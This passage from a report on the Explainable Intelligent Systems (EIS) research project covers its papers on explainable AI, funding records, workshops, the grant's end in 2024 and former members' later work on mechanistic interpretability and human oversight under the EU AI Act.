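The philosopher Maya Krishnan had objected more radically that terms like "understanding" cause more trouble than they are worth, and that researchers should work directly on fairness and the other things people want. Speith and colleagues answered that many different demands involve the same gaps in understanding, so it is useful to describe those gaps separately. They also argued that no one can say how explanations contribute to fairness without an independent account of what the explanations achieve. This seems right for April, who needs to know why the system rejected her. It is less convincing where an auditor can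 settle the question by checking the system's outputs statistically, since he may need little insight into how the system works.

### How far the disciplines worked together

The paper on trust separates what people feel about a system from what they can justifiably believe, the paper on opacity examines what hinders understanding, and the paper on abilities makes understanding measurable. None of them reports a new experiment. They draw on earlier findings from psychology, and the 2024 paper also takes from psychology the demand for a concept that researchers can test. Speith and colleagues left later research to determine which experimental designs measure the abilities best.

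None of the three papers has an author from law. The computer science expertise came mainly from Speith and Sterz, who had also trained as philosophers. Langer and colleagues' earlier paper on desiderata had authors from more of the disciplines than any of these three.

### Explaining a whole system

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook, two of the project's philosophers, discussed what researchers themselves need to understand. They criticised XAI researchers for a "divide-and-conquer strategy" that does not show how a trained system works as a whole. They argued that meeting some of society's demands, including safety, requires this kind of understanding.

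As a remedy, Kästner and Crook proposed mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms by which a trained model works. In their 2023 preprint, they recommended the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover how complex systems function, which involve combining different experimental methods, testing hypotheses and revising theories as results come in. Kästner had worked on mechanistic explanation, an established part of the philosophy of science, since her doctorate, and was now applying it to AI.

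*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) builds on this proposal. It distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and cites Kästner and Crook on the coordinated research that the second kind requires. April would probably get little out of a complete account of the hiring system's mechanisms, though a developer who has to make sure the system is safe might need one.

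### Papers with two funders

The papers on trust, opacity and abilities all credit the research centre CPEC as well as EIS. Speith had a second affiliation with CPEC while he was in Bayreuth. One therefore cannot attribute these papers to either the Volkswagen Foundation's grant or CPEC's grant alone.

Publication lists do not solve the problem. The University of Bayreuth's *Projekte* (2026) lists four papers under EIS, all of which are also among the nine on the university's CPEC list. The EIS list is incomplete because the university's database has the project under three spellings of its title. At least two more papers from 2024 are under the other spellings, and both are also on the CPEC list. The database assigns the paper by Speith and colleagues to CPEC, although the authors credit both grants.

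The funding for Kästner and Crook's paper on mechanistic interpretability is clearer. Its database entry lists the Volkswagen Foundation as the funder, and the paper is not on the CPEC list.

In their 2021 acknowledgements, Kästner and colleagues credited four EIS grant numbers, beginning with 98509. The 2023 paper on opacity, which Kästner also co-wrote, omits that number and adds a new one, 9B830. The Foundation probably issued the new number when her part of the project moved to Bayreuth. If the move also brought additional money, that would explain some of the 360,000 euros above the announced sum, but a new grant number is not evidence of a larger budget.

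## The end of the grant and what continued

The main grant for EIS ended on 31 May 2024. The Volkswagen Foundation gives the project's status in its database as "beendet" (ended).

Several other websites are out of date. In August 2026, the University of Bayreuth's *Projects* still listed EIS under "Current Projects". Saarland University's *EIS -- Explainable Intelligent Systems* gives the dates 2019 to 2024 in its heading, but the text below refers to mid-2024 as in the future. The project's home page was still in the present tense in June 2026, although the newest post on its website dates from April 2022. The biography for *Responsible AI* (2025), a talk Kästner gave that July, describes her as the current head of EIS. Eleven months later, the University of Bayreuth's *We provide answers* (2026) used "led" instead.

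The entries in the present tense are probably out of date. None of them mentions funding after May 2024, so this report uses the Foundation's date.

### Why the programme could not renew the grant

EIS could not apply to the Volkswagen Foundation's AI and Society initiative for a second main grant. Ulrike Bischler, a member of the Foundation's staff, said in the 2025 interview *AI & Society* that the last deadline for applications was the end of 2020. Saarland University had announced the EIS grant that December, so the initiative stopped taking applications before the project's main phase began. The Foundation held a closing symposium in April 2025.

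It was more flexible about grants it had already awarded. Miriam Reinhart, the programme's project manager, recalled that teams could extend their projects, reallocate money and add new topics, which was especially important during the coronavirus pandemic. An extension might explain the extra month of the EIS grant, but reallocation alone would not explain the extra money.

Bischler thought the programme had achieved one of its central goals, building a community of researchers from technology and the social sciences. She was more cautious about the findings. Many detailed results were already out of date when the teams presented them at the symposium, because the software or its uses had changed. She expected general insights into ethics, user training and interdisciplinary work to last longer.

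The main EIS papers should age fairly well by that standard. A list of reasons why people cannot understand a system does not depend on a particular software version. But when the interviewer asked which projects had stayed with them, neither Bischler nor Reinhart mentioned EIS. Their examples included a comic about AI in court and a flashing cup that reminds elderly people to drink.

The criticism Bischler reported was mostly about the length of the funding. Many researchers would have liked more time to build lasting research structures. She replied that other funders were already active by the time the programme ended, and that the Foundation had helped to set their direction. The funder is the source for both the criticism and the reply, and Bischler did not name the other funders.

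The Foundation still funds AI research, but its newer schemes would not have suited EIS. The largest one that Reinhart described offers up to two million euros over five years for new AI research groups. Postdocs must set up these groups in Lower Saxony, which rules out the three EIS universities.

### No formal successor

No project seems to have succeeded EIS as a whole. The nearest candidate is "For the Greater Good? Deepfakes in Criminal Prosecution" (FoGG), which Kästner leads in Bayreuth with professors Niklas Kühl (information systems) and Christian Rückert (criminal law). Deepfakes are synthetic recordings that imitate real people. According to the University of Bayreuth's *One Million Euros for Research on Deepfakes in Law Enforcement* (2025), FoGG received 992,400 euros for three years from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt).

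FoGG has a similar mix of disciplines to EIS but addresses different questions: when investigators may use cloned voices or faces in undercover work, and how courts should respond when a defendant claims that a video is fake. According to bidt's *For the Greater Good?*, the researchers will turn their recommendations into an interactive demonstration tool. Kästner is the only former EIS investigator in the project, and neither the university nor bidt mentions EIS in describing it.

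### The workshops and lectures

The workshop series, Issues in Explainable AI, had spread beyond EIS by the time the grant ended. The EIS *Events* page lists five more workshops after the first, which was held in Saarbrücken in 2019.

| Number | Place and date | Theme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Cambridge, May 2021 | Understanding and explaining in healthcare |
| 3 | Hanover, 8–9 October 2021 | Bias and discrimination in algorithmic decisions |
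| 4 | Delft, 23–25 May 2022 | Explainable AI between ethics and epistemology |
| 5 | Dortmund, 5–7 September 2022 | Understanding black boxes |
| 6 or 7 | Paderborn, 15–17 May 2024 | Ethics and normativity of explainable AI |

Partner institutions hosted the second, third and fourth workshops: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, the BIAS project on algorithmic discrimination at Leibniz University Hannover, and TU Delft. The invitation to Delft, SIGCIS's *Registration*, raised the question of how far there is an obligation to make AI systems explainable at all.

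Schmidt and her doctoral student Sara Mann brought the series back to EIS with the fifth workshop, which the Volkswagen Foundation funded, according to Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Issues in XAI #5* (2022). Only two of the 13 confirmed speakers, Mann and the psychologist Tim Hunsicker, belonged to the EIS team. The organisers asked what it means to understand an opaque system, and whether this differs between law and medicine. They also wanted to compare technical methods, such as surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the opaque one, and perturbation-based methods, which change the input slightly and record how the output changes. Speith and colleagues took up the first question in their 2024 paper, which describes understanding as a set of abilities.

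The Paderborn workshop took place two weeks before the grant ended. Its organisers came from "Constructing Explainability", a research centre that had not been a partner in the series. In their call for abstracts, *Ethics and Normativity of Explainable AI* (Paderborn University, 2024), they wrote that explanations have only instrumental value and can be a burden, so they wanted to establish when an explanation is useful and to whom. In the programme, Paderborn University also warned that explanations can be used to manipulate users or to win acceptance for technology that is ethically or legally unacceptable.

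This was more sceptical than the Dortmund workshop, and one talk was titled "The (Ethical) Uselessness of XAI". Another argued that explainable AI does not provide explanations in terms of reasons, which several EIS philosophers had said were needed for responsible use and reasonable trust. Nobody from the EIS team is listed as a speaker. Tobias Matzner, one of the organisers, also became a guest editor of a journal collection on the same subject, which TU Delft announced in very similar words.

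The Paderborn workshop is number 6 in the EIS list and in the call for abstracts (deadline November 2023), but number 7 in the later programme and in Paderborn University's *XAI #7-Workshop* (2024). The organisers evidently changed the number after the call but gave no reason, and neither they nor EIS list another workshop between Dortmund and Paderborn.

By then, four of the founders had formed a steering committee to find new hosts. Its members were Kästner, Schmidt, Juan Durán from Delft and Rune Nyrup, who had moved from Cambridge to Aarhus. EIS had also announced future workshops at CPEC and in Bayreuth, but its workshop list does not include either.

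Three of the four committee members spoke at a meeting in Aarhus in June 2025, which shows that the founders stayed in touch. The meeting probably should not be counted as another Issues in Explainable AI workshop, because it was for philosophers, whereas that series had invited several disciplines, and Aarhus University's *Workshop* (2025) does not describe it as part of the series.

The team's lecture series, "Explainable AI and Society", seems to have stopped earlier. It ran in autumn 2021, summer 2022 and autumn 2022, and then in Dortmund in autumn 2023. People could attend in person or online. EIS said on its events page that it would post details of the next series, but it never did.

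Some members also ran a conference track on responsible and trustworthy AI in Crete in October 2023. The conference was held in Crete again a year later, five months after the grant had ended, and its proceedings include a five-page paper, *Responsible and Trusted AI*. According to the publication list of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Thorsten Helfer, Kevin Baum, Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil, Schmidt and Markus Langer wrote it. All five had worked on EIS, and they came from philosophy, computer science, law and psychology.

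### Posts and centres

Schmidt became a full professor of theoretical philosophy on 1 January 2025. TU Dortmund's *Eva Schmidt* shows that she had held a tenure-track post there since 2019, before the main grant began. The professorship was therefore not a result of EIS, though her work in the project may have helped her get it.

Eva Schmidt is also a principal investigator for trustworthy AI at the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, and its "Values Chair". Her TU Dortmund and Lamarr Institute profiles both describe her as a member of EIS, but neither connects the project to her Lamarr post. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds her two other current projects, on conflicts between norms for belief and on perception.

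In Bayreuth, Kästner helped to build a master's programme in philosophy and computer science that should outlast any single grant. The university announced it in February 2024, while EIS was still running. The four-semester programme is taught in English and covers programming, machine learning, ethics and epistemology, according to the University of Bayreuth's *New Master's degree programme* (2024). The University of Bayreuth's *Faculty* lists Kästner as head of the programme. The announcement does not mention EIS, but EIS listed a summer school in Bayreuth in July 2023 under the same title, "Philosophy and Computer Science".

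In July 2024 the University of Bayreuth founded the Research Center for AI in Science & Society (RAIS²), which connects AI researchers across the university's faculties (University of Bayreuth, 2024). Kästner leads the part that studies AI's effects on society. The University of Bayreuth's *Board* lists her and Kühl, her partner in the deepfakes project, as the centre's two directors, and Timo Speith as part of its management. The university does not present the centre as a continuation of EIS either.

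Langer changed universities three times during the main grant, moving from Saarbrücken to Marburg in January 2023, to Göttingen that October and to Freiburg in February 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer*. That page is one of the few that list EIS under past projects. One of his two current projects is part of a research group on technology in the justice system and has funding from the Daimler and Benz Foundation until 2028. The other, "Contextualized Actionable Explications", belongs to CPEC, and DFG's *Project Details* confirms that he heads the project. Its title is close to the EIS aim of a context-sensitive framework for explainability, but the project began in 2023, so it overlapped with EIS.

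TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) reported on 26 November that the DFG was funding CPEC for a third period with about 13 million euros, seven times the main grant for EIS. The researchers in Saarbrücken therefore had a lasting structure of the kind the programme's critics had asked for. This gives little support to Bischler's reply, because the DFG was already funding CPEC before the main grant for EIS began.

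Baum left Saarland University for DFKI, where he leads a group on responsible AI and machine ethics. DFKI describes its approach as combining explicit moral principles with learning from human feedback, while leaving final decisions to people. On his old page at Saarland University, Baum wrote that he would always be associated with Hermanns' group, "if only because of" the ethics lecture and EIS. He did not call his new work a continuation of the project.

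### From explanation to human oversight

Several former members now work on human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can step in. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. At Oxford, Baum also studies how to put that part of the Act into practice, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Dr Kevin Baum*.

Hermanns explained the reasoning in an interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (2025). His example was software that screens university applicants. Such software must not discriminate, but he thinks this is almost impossible to achieve with current technology. If a qualified person oversees the system, they can take responsibility for its decisions, and the usual legal remedies, such as insurance and compensation, work again.

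This depends on whether she can do the job. Hermanns wants to know how the system should communicate with her, how she can influence it, when she is actually responsible, and how she would know. He also expects oversight to become a new occupation with its own kinds of stress, which psychologists will have to study.

An overseer who cannot tell a fair rejection from an unfair one would be responsible in name only, so oversight again raises the question of what people need to understand about a system. The question is narrower than the one EIS began with, because the overseer is a trained expert with a definite task, and so it should be easier to test. In a 2024 paper, Langer, Baum and Nadine Schlicker, who had spoken at the Dortmund workshop, approached it through signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell signals from noise. Here the signals are the system's inaccurate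 or unfair outputs.

Hermanns, Baum, Langer and Sarah Sterz had published a longer list of requirements for effective oversight with other colleagues in June 2024, so they must have started on the topic during the grant. Their co-authors included Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer at TU Dresden, CPEC's other site. In 2026 she published a paper with Hermanns, Baum, Langer and others on how the AI Act defines an AI system. Georg Borges, the law professor among the EIS investigators, was not an author of either paper.

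### Publications after the grant

The University of Bayreuth credits two works from after 2024 to EIS in its publication database. Research projects often produce publications long after their funding ends, so these dates are not evidence of new funding.

The first is Barnaby Crook's 281-page doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and the Black Box Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Crook had co-written the project's papers on the sources of opacity and on understanding as a set of abilities, and his dissertation's subject combines these two topics.

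The second is *What is AI ethics, and what is it good for?* (2026), a journal article that aims to clarify debates about AI ethics as a field. Five of its six authors had been on the EIS team: Astrid Schomäcker, Speith, Helfer, Hanwei Zhang and Kästner. Its topic is much broader than explainability, but Speith had already worked on AI ethics in 2024, when he and Jing Xu compared German and Chinese AI ethics guidelines in a paper that the University of Bayreuth also credits to EIS.

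Other recent papers by former members stay closer to the original question, though their university pages do not link them to the grant. In 2025 Schmidt and two co-authors argued that opaque AI systems undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. In 2026 Hunsicker, Langer and colleagues published a paper on explanations as "time-efficiency pitfalls" for clinicians who use AI.

Kästner has become openly critical of XAI. In her 2025 talk, she described a "veritable XAI-hype" built on the idea that explanations will somehow help to make AI systems safe, trustworthy and fair. In the abstract of *Beyond the Hype* (2026), her May talk in Munich, she accepted that XAI helps in some cases but wrote that it has not met society's demands as broadly as it seemed to promise. She attributed this partly to explanations that fail to have the intended effect and partly to problems that traditional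 XAI cannot address at all.

This is compatible with her 2020 statement that trust in AI systems requires understanding, because understanding could be necessary for trust even if current methods often fail to produce it.
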